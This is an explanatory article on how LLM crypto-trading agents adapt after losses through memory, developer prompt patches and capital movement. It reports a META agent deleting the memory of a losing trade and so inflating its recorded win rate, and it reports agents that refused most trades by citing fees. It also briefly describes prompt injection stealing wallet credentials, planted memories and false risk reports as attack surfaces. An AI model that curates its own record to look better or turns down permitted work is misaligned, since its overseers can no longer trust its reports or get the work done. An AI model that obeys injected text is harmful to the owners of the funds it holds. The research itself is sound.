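# Where adaptation happens after AI trading agents lose money on-chain

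## How AI agents lose money on-chain, and why losses are expected to make them coherent

An AI trading agent is a large language model connected to a cryptocurrency wallet and software that can turn the model's output into trades. Many of these agents trade on-chain, meaning that a public blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, records and settles their transactions. Anyone can read the ledger, and completed transactions normally can't be reversed. In February and March 2026, the DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds such agents, ran 3,505 of them for 21 days in a market called DX Terminal Pro, with roughly 5,000 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum network) deposited by users.

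Losing money can affect an agent's later behaviour through three adaptation channels. The agent may use a memory of the loss in later decisions, its developers may change the software around the model, or its backers may move their capital elsewhere. According to an old argument in AI theory, agents with inconsistent preferences lose to everyone else, so competition should gradually leave agents whose choices are consistent. On-chain trading is a good place to examine that prediction because the losses are real and the record is public.

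### One trading cycle

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) documents the DX Terminal Pro cycle from end to end. Each user's ETH sat in a vault, a blockchain program that was the only place the agent could trade from. Twelve to fifteen times an hour, software started a cycle by assembling a prompt for the model from market data, the vault's holdings, the agent's recent actions, some stored notes from earlier cycles, the time, and the owner's instructions. The owner gave these instructions partly as free text and partly through five sliders for things like trade size and appetite for risk.

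All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3-235B. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stayed the same for the whole event. So if the model responded differently for an agent that had just lost a third of its money than for one that had lost nothing, the difference had to come from the prompt.

The model answered with a single command to buy, sell or observe (make no trade). Ordinary software then checked that the token was on the permitted list, that the vault held enough to pay, and that the trade stayed within limits on size and slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price obtained. Only commands that passed went to exchange pools on Base, a blockchain network related to Ethereum, and the resulting holdings appeared in the next prompt. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of the trades that passed the checks settled, but this figure doesn't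 measure the quality of the trades, since bad trades settle too.

After a transaction is checked, it needs a valid signature from the wallet's private key before it can settle. Normally, whoever holds that key controls everything in the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this a poor fit for autonomous agents and recommends delegated authority instead, with spending caps, lists of approved counterparties and emergency revocation. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a stricter design that separates the agent's reasoning from signing. The agent states the transaction it intends, an evaluator grades that statement against a set of rules, and a signing service signs only after verifying the evaluator's decision. DX Terminal Pro let the agent's side of the system submit swaps but not withdraw funds, change the owner's settings or call arbitrary contracts.

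Other trading agents follow much the same sequence. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) maps 185 studies and describes a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with market outcomes feeding back into later decisions. But few research systems run the whole loop in a live market. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most evidence on how agents execute orders still comes from backtests, historical replay or dry runs.

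At the start of this cycle, software puts stored text or data about past events into the prompt. This is in-context memory, the only one of the three channels that can take effect within minutes of a loss and without anyone making a decision.

Developers can change nearly every other part. The software around the model, called the harness, includes the prompt template, tools, memory handling, trade checks and execution. A change to the harness is a patch. Many builders start from an agent framework such as ElizaOS, a harness shared by many projects, instead of writing their own. A patch to the framework can then reach agents whose builders never saw the original loss. Developers could also retrain the model to change its weights, but nothing in the trading cycle does this automatically.

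Capital sets the scale of the cycle from outside it. Owners in DX Terminal Pro could add money, withdraw ETH that the agent had not put into tokens, or pause the agent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of agents in decentralised finance, lists projects that raise money through their own token (ai16z), trade with proprietary money (Alpha Arena), or work through each user's own wallet (Axal and Giza). How backers can withdraw depends on how they supplied the money. A user with a personal wallet can stop the agent. A holder of a project's token can sell it, but the sale removes nothing from the project's treasury, the pool of assets the project itself holds and may trade with. Both count as capital withdrawal, in which backers remove money from an agent or sell their claim on it. Trading losses also shrink an agent's capital, but without any backer's decision, so they are worth counting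 separately.

### Three kinds of loss

The most conspicuous way for an agent to lose money is to have its wallet drained or to send funds to the wrong place. Language models are exposed to this because an attacker can plant instructions in text the model will process, a technique known as prompt injection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, warns that such an attack can lead an agent to reveal or misuse its wallet credentials, where a human user might have recognised the trick. The loss is easy to recognise afterwards because assets left the wallet, nothing came back, and the owner had not authorised the transfer. One such loss is enough to show that something is broken, and the transaction record shows which transfer to investigate.

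A steady drain from fees and poor trades is much harder to see. The ledger records the fees, but not whether each trade was worth its fee. A second paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), separated the two kinds of loss for a later fleet called DXAP, which traded perpetual futures (contracts that track an asset's price and never expire), mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over about seven weeks, the fleet lost $217,000 at a uniform fee rate. With fees set to zero it still lost $148,000, so roughly two thirds of the loss came from the trades.

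An agent can also lose money on a reasonable bet. Suppose a trade has a 60% chance of gaining 10% and a 40% chance of losing 10%. Its expected gain is 2%, so an agent that can find such trades should keep making them, even though it will lose money on four in ten on average. These losses don't mean the agent needs fixing, but on the blockchain they look the same as mistakes, because in both cases the agent bought a token, the price fell, and the agent sold for less.

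The median return in DX Terminal Pro was 0.492×, so a typical vault ended with about half of what its owner had put in, and only 16.2% of vaults finished profitable. These two figures don't show how much of the loss came from bad decisions and how much from unfavorable conditions. The agents could trade only 12 memecoins (tokens whose value rests mostly on attention), the rules periodically eliminated the weakest token, and all the vaults operated during the same three weeks.

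How many trades would settle the matter for a single agent? Take invented numbers. An agent loses 0.2% on its average trade, and individual results scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4%. After $n$ independent trades, the measured average carries a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of $4/\sqrt{n}$ percent. A common rule of thumb treats an average as distinguishable from zero once it lies two standard errors away, which requires

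$$2 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.2, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2 \times 4}{0.2}\right)^2 = 1{,}600.$$

The estimate of 1,600 trades is optimistic, because with that many trades the true average lies exactly at the threshold and the measured average will fall short of it about half the time. Detecting the drain four times in five takes about 3,200 trades. The vaults in DX Terminal Pro averaged about four on-chain actions a day (about 300,000 actions across 3,505 vaults over 21 days), and at that pace even 1,600 trades take more than a year.

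The money may not last that long. If every trade stakes the whole account, a mean loss of 0.2% per trade leaves an expected balance of about 4% of the original after 1,600 trades. An agent that stakes a tenth of its account each time still has an expected loss of about 27%.

That calculation also assumes that the trades are independent. Positions that an agent opens on the same day rise and fall with the same market, so they provide fewer separate observations than their number suggests. Barton and colleagues concluded from their own retracted findings that researchers should treat the market day as the unit of evidence, because intervals they had computed trade by trade were about 2.5 times too narrow. If the same factor applied to the invented agent, it would need $2.5^2$ times as many trades, or 10,000 instead of 1,600, spread over correspondingly more days.

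Pooling many agents helps less than one would hope, for the same reason. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. Statistically, those purchases were closer to one bet than to 1,544. Small differences in timing also add noise. When Barton and colleagues ran identical trading set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart, one pair finished at −$88 and +$21, and another at +$17 and −$38. In a different comparison, byte-identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart. If a developer had changed one word in one of those templates, they could easily have attributed the gap to that change.

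### Coherence and the money pump

An agent is coherent when it chooses as if it had a single consistent ranking of outcomes and, under uncertainty, maximised expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Being coherent does not determine what an agent should want, and a coherent agent can still forecast badly.

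The standard argument for coherence is that incoherent agents accept dominated trades. A trade or series of trades is dominated if, whatever happens, it leaves the agent worse off than another it could have made. In the simplest case, the money pump, each trade looks acceptable to the agent, but the series as a whole is certain to leave it with less than it started with.

Suppose an agent prefers token A to token B, B to C, and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay a fee for the better token. It starts with A. Offered C, it swaps, because it prefers C to A. Offered B, it swaps again, and then it swaps B for A. If each swap costs 2.3%, which was the real fee in DX Terminal Pro, and prices stand still, the agent keeps

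$$0.977 \times 0.977 \times 0.977 \approx 0.933$$

of its starting value. It holds the token it began with and about 93.3% as much of it. Nothing has changed in its preferences, so the same three offers will work again, and after ten rounds it has about half left. No swindler is necessary here. The fees go to the exchange and to those who supply its liquidity, and the agent would have done better by sitting still.

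A real agent might trade from A to C to B and back to A over a week because news arrived or prices moved, with consistent preferences at each moment. A money pump requires the agent to hold circular preferences all at once, and a list of completed swaps doesn't show whether it did.

In his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a version of the argument with pizza toppings, then extends it to uncertain outcomes by adapting an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $u(x)$ is the utility of receiving $x$, with $u(0) = 0$, the first preference requires $u(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{M})$. The second requires $0.45\,u(5\text{M}) > 0.5\,u(1\text{M})$, or equivalently $u(1\text{M})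 < 0.9\,u(5\text{M})$, so no assignment of utilities satisfies both.

Yudkowsky turns the inconsistency into a loss using a coin flip and a switch. The coin decides whether the person gets nothing or gets to play. Playing gives the person a certain $1 million if the switch is on A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is on B. The switch starts on A. Before the flip, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then allows play, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the person pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved one or two cents, depending on how the coin landed.

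He notes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. He also describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and leaves the proofs to the mathematical literature.

### The competition argument

Money pumps show that incoherence can lose an agent money, but they don't by themselves show that anything will make the agent more coherent. The usual source for that further claim is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems of almost any design will come to represent their goals as utility functions. In a talk on the same material, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that anyone who can profit from an agent's inconsistencies has a reason to find and exploit them, so other agents in an economy push each participant toward more rational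 behaviour. He compares this to biological evolution, where rival species exploit each other's weaknesses and natural selection tends to remove those weaknesses.

Omohundro supplies the pressure, then, and Yudkowsky the link between avoiding dominated trades and maximising expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits both as the inspiration for the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Neither of them was writing about language models with wallets. Applied to on-chain trading agents, their reasoning needs four premises:

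1. Incoherent agents lose. An agent whose choices fit no consistent ranking will sooner or later accept dominated trades, and other traders or plain fees will take its money.
2. Losses cause change. Something about the agent, or about how much money it controls, becomes different because it lost. Memory, patches and movement of capital are the candidates.
3. The change is toward coherence. It has to repair the inconsistency that caused the loss. An agent that merely trades less often, or that swaps one inconsistency for another, does not satisfy this premise.
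4. The change lasts and spreads. It must survive into later trading cycles and reach other agents, or those agents must lose their capital to ones that already trade coherently.

If all four hold, the agents that still control money after enough trading should behave roughly like expected-utility maximisers, even if nobody designed them to. Critics dispute the reasoning from its first step, as the title of *There are no coherence theorems* suggests. Omohundro himself said in the talk that markets and evolution put pressure only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting, so a weakness no rival has found can persist. He expected a self-improving AI to go further by examining its own structure and removing weaknesses before anyone exploited them. A trading agent with fixed weights cannot change its own parameters this way, so any adaptation after a loss has to come from its memory,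 its developers or its backers.

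## How memory of past losses changes an agent's trades

A model with fixed weights can respond to an earlier loss only through what the harness puts in its next prompt. Even without a memory system, the prompt lists the agent's holdings, which are smaller after a loss. But a smaller balance doesn't show which trade lost the money, or why, so developers build a loop that records finished trades as text and adds that text to later prompts when it might be useful.

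### From a finished trade to the next prompt

*Agent4Crypto* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in a system that trades a single cryptocurrency once a day. For each decision, the software records the market summary, the risk assessment, the trade, and any earlier lessons that were in the prompt. Once the next day's opening price is known, the software compares the portfolio's return after fees with the market's return, and a language model labels the decision successful, failed or neutral.

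Another call to the model condenses the episode into a lesson, which is a short trading principle. If that call returns nothing, the software stores a standard lesson so the episode isn't lost. It stores each lesson with a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On the next trading day, the software turns the current market state into a query, finds the three lessons whose vectors are closest to the query's, and adds them to the prompts of three trader agents with aggressive, neutral and conservative instructions.

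One lesson retrieved this way in June 2026 was that "oversold readings require de-risking, not automatic reversal buying". Traders call an asset oversold when its price has dropped so quickly that they expect a rebound, so the lesson was to reduce risk rather than buy just because the price had fallen a lot.

*Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces META, a system that stores particular trades instead of general principles. Each memory contains the market state, the action, the profit or loss, and a reflection of three to five sentences that the model writes once the result is known. Before a new decision, META retrieves up to five past episodes with similar market conditions. Afterwards, the model adds the new episode and can revise or delete the ones it retrieved.

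The search method made a large difference. When Xu and colleagues searched by the wording of the agents' market reports, similarity scores averaged about 0.90 for every asset, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores hardly varied, so they were barely useful for separating relevant episodes from irrelevant ones. Searching by recent prices, volumes and technical indicators gave lower and more varied scores, and the share of correct calls on S&P 500 futures rose from 56% to 64%.

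### What can change while the weights stay fixed

The loop is easier to reason about in symbols. Let $s_t$ be what the prompt contains about the market and the account at time $t$, let $M_t$ be everything in the memory store, and let $m_t$ be the part of the store that reaches the prompt. Then

$$m_t = R(M_t, s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t, m_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

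Here $R$ is the retrieval step, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is its outcome, and $U$ is the step that judges the trade and writes the lesson. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. $\theta$ has no time index because trading never changes it.

If someone erases the store, the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t, \varnothing)$, the same as that of a new agent with the same model and account. The only remaining effect of a year of losses is then the smaller balance.

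Memory can also fail because there is too much of it. A prompt has a maximum length, and developers usually set a much lower limit, such as three lessons in Agent4Crypto. Once the agent has stored more lessons than the limit allows, including one in the prompt means leaving out another.

If the relevant lesson is in $M_t$ but $R$ doesn't select it, the agent acts that time as if it had never written the lesson. It can repeat a mistake it diagnosed correctly weeks before.

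The model may not follow a lesson from a past loss even when the lesson is in its prompt, because the weights determine how much that text shifts the probabilities of its outputs. A trade check in the harness, by contrast, blocks a forbidden trade every time.

### Thirty days with and without memory

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether storing lessons improves trading. It gave each of five models two accounts with $10,000 in simulated money, one with a store for lessons and one without. From 13 April to 13 May 2026, the models traded six cryptocurrencies and seventeen US stocks at live prices, making a decision every four hours.

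The stores started empty. During any decision, the model could search its store or add a lesson, which had to consist of a condition, an observation and a rule. Models without a store could still look up recent decisions and the account's profit or loss, so the experiment measures what written lessons add to a plain trading record.

The table gives the results that Zhao and colleagues report. Tail loss is the average return over the worst 5% of measurement intervals, and drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak.

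| Model | Lessons stored | Return without memory | Return with memory | Tail loss without | Tail loss with | Drawdown without | Drawdown with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | +3.45% | +1.99% | −0.41% | −0.28% | 1.41% | 1.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | −0.12% | +1.78% | −0.45% | −0.05% | 2.70% | 0.13% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 93 | +3.46% | +2.14% | −0.66% | −0.61% | 2.42% | 2.36% |
| Grok-4.20 | 12 | −2.07% | +0.84% | −1.10% | −0.27% | 4.31% | 1.01% |
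| Qwen3-Max | 11 | +6.83% | +0.33% | −0.70% | −0.32% | 2.84% | 1.33% |

Every model had a smaller tail loss with memory, and all but GPT-5.4 had a smaller drawdown. Returns were higher with memory for DeepSeek and Grok and lower for the other three. Across the five models, accounts with memory earned an average of 1.42%, compared with 2.31% for those without.

Memory seems to have changed which trades the agents made as well as how large they were, and for three of the five models the change in selection was for the worse. If memory had only made the agents hold more cash, their gains and losses would have shrunk in about the same proportion. Qwen3-Max's tail loss fell from 0.70% to 0.32%, so by a rough calculation its return should have fallen from 6.83% to about 3.1%, but it fell to 0.33%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also earned less than the same calculation predicts (about 2.4% and 3.2%). DeepSeek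 and Grok did better than it predicts, because they lost money without memory and made money with it, while smaller trades alone would only have reduced their losses.

Each comparison is between single accounts over one month, so the differences in return could easily be noise, like the gaps between Barton and colleagues' identical set-ups. The result on tail losses is somewhat firmer because all five pairs differ in the same direction. That would happen about one time in sixteen if memory had no effect and the pairs were independent, but they aren't independent because all the accounts traded through the same month.

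The number of lessons an agent stored doesn't explain how much its tail loss fell. GPT-5.4 added only one lesson all month, but it searched its store 332 times and its tail loss fell by about a third. Gemini stored 93 lessons, and its tail loss barely changed. Three language models that judged the agents gave Gemini high marks for the content of its lessons but the lowest marks for using them. Grok, with only 12 lessons, got the highest marks for use.

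Being told to look for lessons may make a model more cautious, whatever the lessons contain. An account with irrelevant or scrambled lessons would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

### The cost of "do not chase"

GPT-5.4's one lesson was to avoid buying Bitcoin and Ether because they had already gone up, when prices were near a recent high and the relative strength index (RSI) was elevated. RSI is a 0-to-100 gauge of how strongly a price has been rising. Because the rule refers to a recent high rather than a fixed price, it continued to apply as Bitcoin climbed. In 88% of the decisions that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the model identified nothing new worth storing. Its account finished about 1.5 percentage points behind that of an otherwise identical agent without memory.

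Qwen3-Max gave up more by being cautious. In early May, SOL, the token of the Solana network, had risen about 10% in a week. The Qwen account without memory started buying SOL late on 8 May, and its value rose by $254 to $10,758 by 12 May. The account with memory kept retrieving two of its own rules. One was to hold a slightly losing position bought without borrowed money and wait for good news. The other was to consider trimming a slightly profitable position once the RSI passed 80. This account kept its Ether, bought no SOL, and gained $31 over the same period.

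Similar caution also helped DeepSeek's account with memory. On 7 and 8 May, it retrieved a rule to wait for trading volume to recover before buying, and it kept $9,330 in cash. Its twin without memory held Bitcoin, SOL and BNB, and increased its exposure in the hope of a rebound that didn't happen. By 13 May the account with memory was $185 ahead, but the two accounts had been diverging since April, so these two decisions can explain only part of that lead.

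Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents' memories accumulated experience in controlling risk rather than a strategy for maximising returns. If so, whether memory appears to help depends heavily on the market's direction. The market rose during the month they studied, and buying and holding made money.

### Memory in a falling market

Gan and colleagues tested Agent4Crypto on historical prices for Bitcoin, Ether and XRP, over 75 days each between April and July 2026. The agent used GPT-5.4 and paid a 0.1% fee on every trade, and the results were averaged over five runs. In these falling markets, buying and holding lost 15.2% on Bitcoin, 31.8% on Ether and 22.4% on XRP. Agent4Crypto made 6.7% on Bitcoin and lost 4.8% on Ether and 2.4% on XRP.

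Gan and colleagues removed the lesson store together with the agent that reviews past decisions and the agent that assesses risk. Returns then fell by 0.4 percentage points on Bitcoin, 0.8 on Ether and 3.9 on XRP. Because all three parts were removed at once, memory could account for most of the drop or none of it. Even without them, the system beat buying and holding by at least 16 points on each asset, so most of its advantage must have come from something else.

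A second kind of memory, a running score of how each trader agent's last five recommendations would have turned out, stayed in place throughout that test. The scores are among the inputs to a small neural network that sets how much weight each of the three traders gets in the final decision. The developers trained this network on the month before each test and then froze it, but the scores kept changing. An aggressive trader whose recent advice would have lost money can therefore lose influence without a written lesson. Giving the three traders equal weights instead lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the asset.

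The paper's showcase example of memory is less impressive than it first appears, because the agent had almost no Ether to sell. On 23 June 2026, the prompts included the lesson about oversold readings, all three traders recommended selling Ether, and the price fell 3.5% by the next day. After the trade, the agent held about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ ETH, worth less than a hundredth of a cent. At most, the lesson stopped the agent from buying back in that day. A competing system did buy back in and lost 2.7% of its portfolio.

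### Memory when the agent has to trade

If memory mainly makes agents cautious, it is useful to look at an agent with almost no cautious option, such as META. Its prompt requires the model to go long (bet on a rise) or short (bet on a fall) every time and prohibits holding. Xu and colleagues scored each decision by how many of the next three four-hour closing prices were on the predicted side.

With memory, that accuracy rose on all five assets that they tested:

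| Asset | Coin flip | QuantAgent | META without memory | META with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil futures | 49.0% | 57.7% | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| S&P 500 futures | 41.3% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Nasdaq-100 futures | 41.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
| QQQ (a Nasdaq-100 fund) | 39.7% | 59.7% | 55.0% | 61.5% |
| Bitcoin | 44.3% | 50.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |

The 22-point gain on Nasdaq futures starts from a score below that of a coin flip. Coin flips should be right about half the time, but here they scored as low as 39.7%, so chance alone can apparently move these scores by ten points.

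The version of META without memory is also a weak baseline. It did worse on every asset than QuantAgent, an earlier trading system with no long-term memory, perhaps because removing memory from a system designed around it does extra damage. Compared with QuantAgent, META with memory scored 9.0 points higher on S&P futures, 8.7 on Nasdaq futures, 5.3 on Bitcoin and 1.8 on QQQ, but 1.7 points lower on crude oil. These smaller differences are probably the fairer estimate of what the design adds, though the two systems differ in more than memory.

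Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better returns. On crude oil, META predicted the price direction correctly 56% of the time, but it lost money and had a lower return than the coin flip. The simulation left out fees and slippage, which would make all these results worse in a live market.

### Learning the limits of a risk check

Market results are noisy feedback. Risk checks give much more consistent feedback, because a trade that breaches a fixed limit today would breach it tomorrow. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) tested whether models learn from risk-check feedback.

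The models chose weekly allocations among the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether on historical data. Before each trade, software could block the proposal or clip it, cutting the position to an acceptable size. Later prompts included how often the software had blocked or clipped proposals, as well as rejected orders, slippage, examples of recent failures, and a summary of up to 52 earlier decisions.

Over 52 weeks of reports, the share of decisions that the risk checks stopped or clipped fell from 1.000 to 0.769, without producing a profit. The improvement was modest, given how easy the lesson was to learn.

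The fall in the intervention rate does not by itself show that memory was the cause, because it compares earlier and later decisions in the same run, and both the market and the portfolio changed in between. The run is also short, so three fewer interventions in a thirteen-week quarter are enough to lower the rate from 1.000 to 0.769. A model can also meet a limit on position size by proposing smaller positions, without getting better at choosing what to buy.

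Xue's comparison is better suited to testing cause. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, traded the same 52 weeks under three conditions: with true risk reports, with reports in the same format but with made-up values, and with no reports. If models behave differently with true reports than with made-up ones, the content of the reports must matter, not only their presence.

True reports brought some models' proposals closer to what the checks would allow and raised other models' returns. In some cases, however, models earned more in the short run with made-up reports or no reports than with true ones.

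Even this design doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the true reports combined feedback on the latest decisions with the summary of older ones. A model that improved might have been reacting only to last week's feedback. Separating the two would require a condition in which the model sees recent feedback but no long-term summary.

Xue isolated memory in a simpler test of a rule-based strategy in simulated markets. One version reduced its positions after drawdowns, rejected orders or risk events and slightly increased them after steady gains, while the other did not use its history. Memory raised the average return from 42.3% to 42.7% and cut the largest drawdown from 2.5% to 2.2%. The effect is small partly because Xue deliberately made the memory rule conservative. The test is also weak evidence about language models, which have to work out for themselves what a past loss implies.

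### Learning from luck

A bet that wins 60% of the time can be worth repeating, but a judge that looks at one result at a time will mark it as a failure 40% of the time, and each failure can produce a lesson against it. Agent4Crypto judges every decision on a single day's return, and META shows its model at most five past trades. Both use far less data than the 1,600 trades needed to detect a small but steady loss in the earlier example.

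In META's published case study, the system retrieved two earlier short positions before a Bitcoin trade. The model had opened both for the same three stated reasons: the price was below its moving averages, a momentum indicator was negative, and the chart showed a pattern called a descending triangle. One trade made 571 and the other lost 150. The reflection on the winning trade attributes the gain to "precise identification of the descending triangle", while the reflection on the losing trade attributes the loss to the model overestimating the downward momentum. The stated reasons could not have distinguished the two trades beforehand. The most natural reading is that the same set-up sometimes wins and sometimes loses, but neither reflection draws that conclusion.

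The new trade was another short, and it made money. The model then deleted the memory of the trade that had lost 150, on the grounds that it had repeatedly underperformed in similar contexts. Counting the new trade, the agent had retrieved or made five similar shorts, three of which had won. The deletion left three winners out of four, raising the win rate in memory from 60% to 75%. An agent that deletes its losing trades will gradually overrate whatever it usually does.

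### Lessons that reach too far

A lesson drawn correctly from one trade can be wrong for the next. Qwen3-Max had two rules for when to hold or trim an existing position. In May, with these rules in place, the agent stayed out of a rally in a different asset, a situation neither rule covered.

The memory in LiveMACE also makes such lessons hard to correct. The model can search its store and add lessons to it, but it can't edit or delete them. To keep out duplicates, the software rejects any new lesson whose similarity to an existing one is 0.9 or more. Suppose the store contains "avoid buying near recent highs" and the model later tries to add "avoid buying near recent highs unless volume is rising". The second rule is better, but the software may reject it as too similar to the first.

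Qwen's pair of rules can also treat identical holdings differently because of what each account paid for them. Suppose two accounts hold the same amount of Ether at the same market price, with the RSI at 85, but one is down 3% on its purchase and the other is up 5%. The rules have the first account hold and the second consider selling. The Ether has the same prospects in both accounts, so, taxes aside, an agent that cares only about what it ends up with has no reason to treat them differently. Human investors often do the same thing, selling their winners and keeping their losers, which behavioural economists call the disposition effect. A written record of gains and losses can therefore introduce an inconsistency as well as remove one.

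### Lessons that go out of date

Markets change, so a lesson learned in one period may be useless or harmful in the next, as the timing of the two cryptocurrency experiments illustrates. An agent that studied the LiveMACE accounts on 13 May could reasonably have concluded that caution costs money, since the cautious version of Qwen3-Max had just missed most of a 6.83% gain. But Gan and colleagues date the start of a decline in Bitcoin to around 15 May.

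Developers can make old lessons fade. Zhao and colleagues rank each stored lesson by

$$0.8 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times 0.5^{d/7},$$

where $d$ is the lesson's age in days. The second term is worth 0.2 on the day the model writes the lesson, and it halves every week. At four weeks it has almost vanished, and the old lesson has to be about 0.23 more similar to the present situation than a brand-new one in order to outrank it.

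Giving older memories less weight helps when the market has changed for good, but it pushes lessons from rare events too far down the ranking. When a crash begins, an agent that traded through one two years earlier would have its most valuable lesson near the bottom, unless the memory closely matches the current situation. A slower decay would keep that lesson available, but it would also keep many lessons that no longer apply, so no single half-life suits both permanent changes and rare events.

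### False records

The record may be inaccurate, though this section has so far assumed otherwise. In another LiveMACE run, with extra tools, the account data lagged behind the trades. Gemini submitted an order, looked up its positions, and got the old ones back. It treated the order as delayed and submitted the same trade several more times. Zhao and colleagues discarded the run and fixed the fault. In DX Terminal Pro, memory reinforced false rules from one cycle to the next.

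A model usually cannot independently check the account of past events in its prompt. Xue gave models severe but false risk reports, with repeated violations and large slippage, while their trading was going smoothly. These reports could make the models excessively conservative, even though the portfolio data in the same prompt contradicted them. Xue points out that this makes the feedback channel an attack surface. Researchers have also shown that planted memories can misdirect agents built on ElizaOS.

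## How developers repaired the agents of DX Terminal Pro

An agent usually can't discover that its memory holds a false record, but its developers can. They can read the prompt, see how the model interpreted it, and change the record or the text around it. The DX Research Group (DXRG) revised its prompt two dozen times before launching DX Terminal Pro, and Barton and colleagues published an unusually detailed account of the faults they found and the edits that reduced them.

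At the live event's fee of 2.3% per swap, buying a token and selling it again left $0.977^2 \approx 95.5\%$ of the money, so the price had to rise by nearly 5% for the trade to break even. An agent that sold a token for no good reason and then bought it back also paid the fee twice.

DXRG made all its repairs before the event, finishing the prompt during roughly three weeks of testing. The record shows how far patches can change an agent's behaviour, but not how developers react to live losses, because DXRG made no patches while the agents were trading real money.

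### The repair cycle

The developers worked through 24 revisions. They ran the agents in a test market, typically about 2,000 over many cycles, with a mix of user-like and randomly generated settings. For every decision, the harness logged the prompt, the model's written reasoning, its command, and the outcome of the trade checks, so the developers could trace a bad decision back to the part of the prompt that had produced it. They then made one narrow change, such as moving a sentence, deleting a number or shortening the memory, and measured again on the same situations.

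To compare versions of the prompt, the developers kept 3,000 saved scenarios to replay, each with its own market data, holdings, owner's strategy and slider settings. Because these inputs stayed fixed, market changes couldn't explain a difference between two versions. The model's answers contain some randomness, so the team drew 60 samples for each slider level. Each replay covered only one decision, but several of the faults built up over many cycles, so the team also needed the long test runs.

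This method avoids most of the noise that makes trading results so slow to interpret. In the invented example from earlier, it took 1,600 trades to detect an average loss of 0.2%. The share of decisions that show a particular fault is much easier to measure. With 60 independent decisions, a share of 57% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{60}} \approx 0.064,$$

or about 6 percentage points, so nobody would confuse it with a share of 3%. In their later paper, Barton and colleagues recommend measuring what agents choose for this reason: such measures can be read within a day, while profits take weeks. But a team that works this way is steering toward behaviour it believes to be good, without finding out whether the behaviour makes money.

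To learn which faults were common, Barton and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning by what had driven each decision to trade, hold back, or choose a trade size. A model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones. In DXRG's own benchmark, MEMEbench, which rebuilt live trading scenarios and rotated the token names, models picked tokens named after animals more often than others even when their explanations cited only market data. The team also compared the labels with the agents' behavior, including how often they traded and how much of their ETH they had invested.

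### A sentence about fees

In version 2.8 of the prompt, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and the agents cited fees in 3% of the reasoning samples. For version 2.9, the team moved the sentence to the first paragraph. The wording, the model and the market stayed the same, and the share of samples in which the agents cited fees rose to 74%.

An agent that considers the fee before the market can find a reason to refuse almost any trade. In the affected tests, fees led the agents' reasoning in 32.5% of their decisions to observe instead of trade. The developers kept the fee in the prompt but added that the tokens' prices typically move 10% to 50% a day, which makes the cost of buying and selling, about 5%, look small by comparison. After this change, that share fell below 10%.

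The patch clearly changed what the agents did, but that isn't evidence that it saved their owners money. Barton and colleagues wanted the agents to weigh fees sensibly, without trading by reflex or thinking only about fees, but they hadn't measured how much weight was sensible. The median vault went on to lose about half its money in the live event, while an agent that refused every trade because of the fee would have lost none.

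Position in the prompt also mattered for the owners' instructions. An owner could mark a strategy as high priority, which was supposed to override the general guidance on how often to trade. But that guidance came earlier in the prompt, and it was still the obstacle in 68.6% of observations. The team fixed this by putting a test before it, so that the model would skip the guidance when a high-priority instruction applied.

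### Numbers that became targets

One of the five sliders set how actively an agent should trade, from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most active. In version 2.9 the team gave each setting a minimum share of cycles in which the agent should observe. The team meant the minimums as rough pacing, but the model treated them as quotas. By version 2.12, agents at setting 3 traded in 10.7% of cycles and those at setting 4 in 12.9%, but those at setting 5 traded in only 8.3%.

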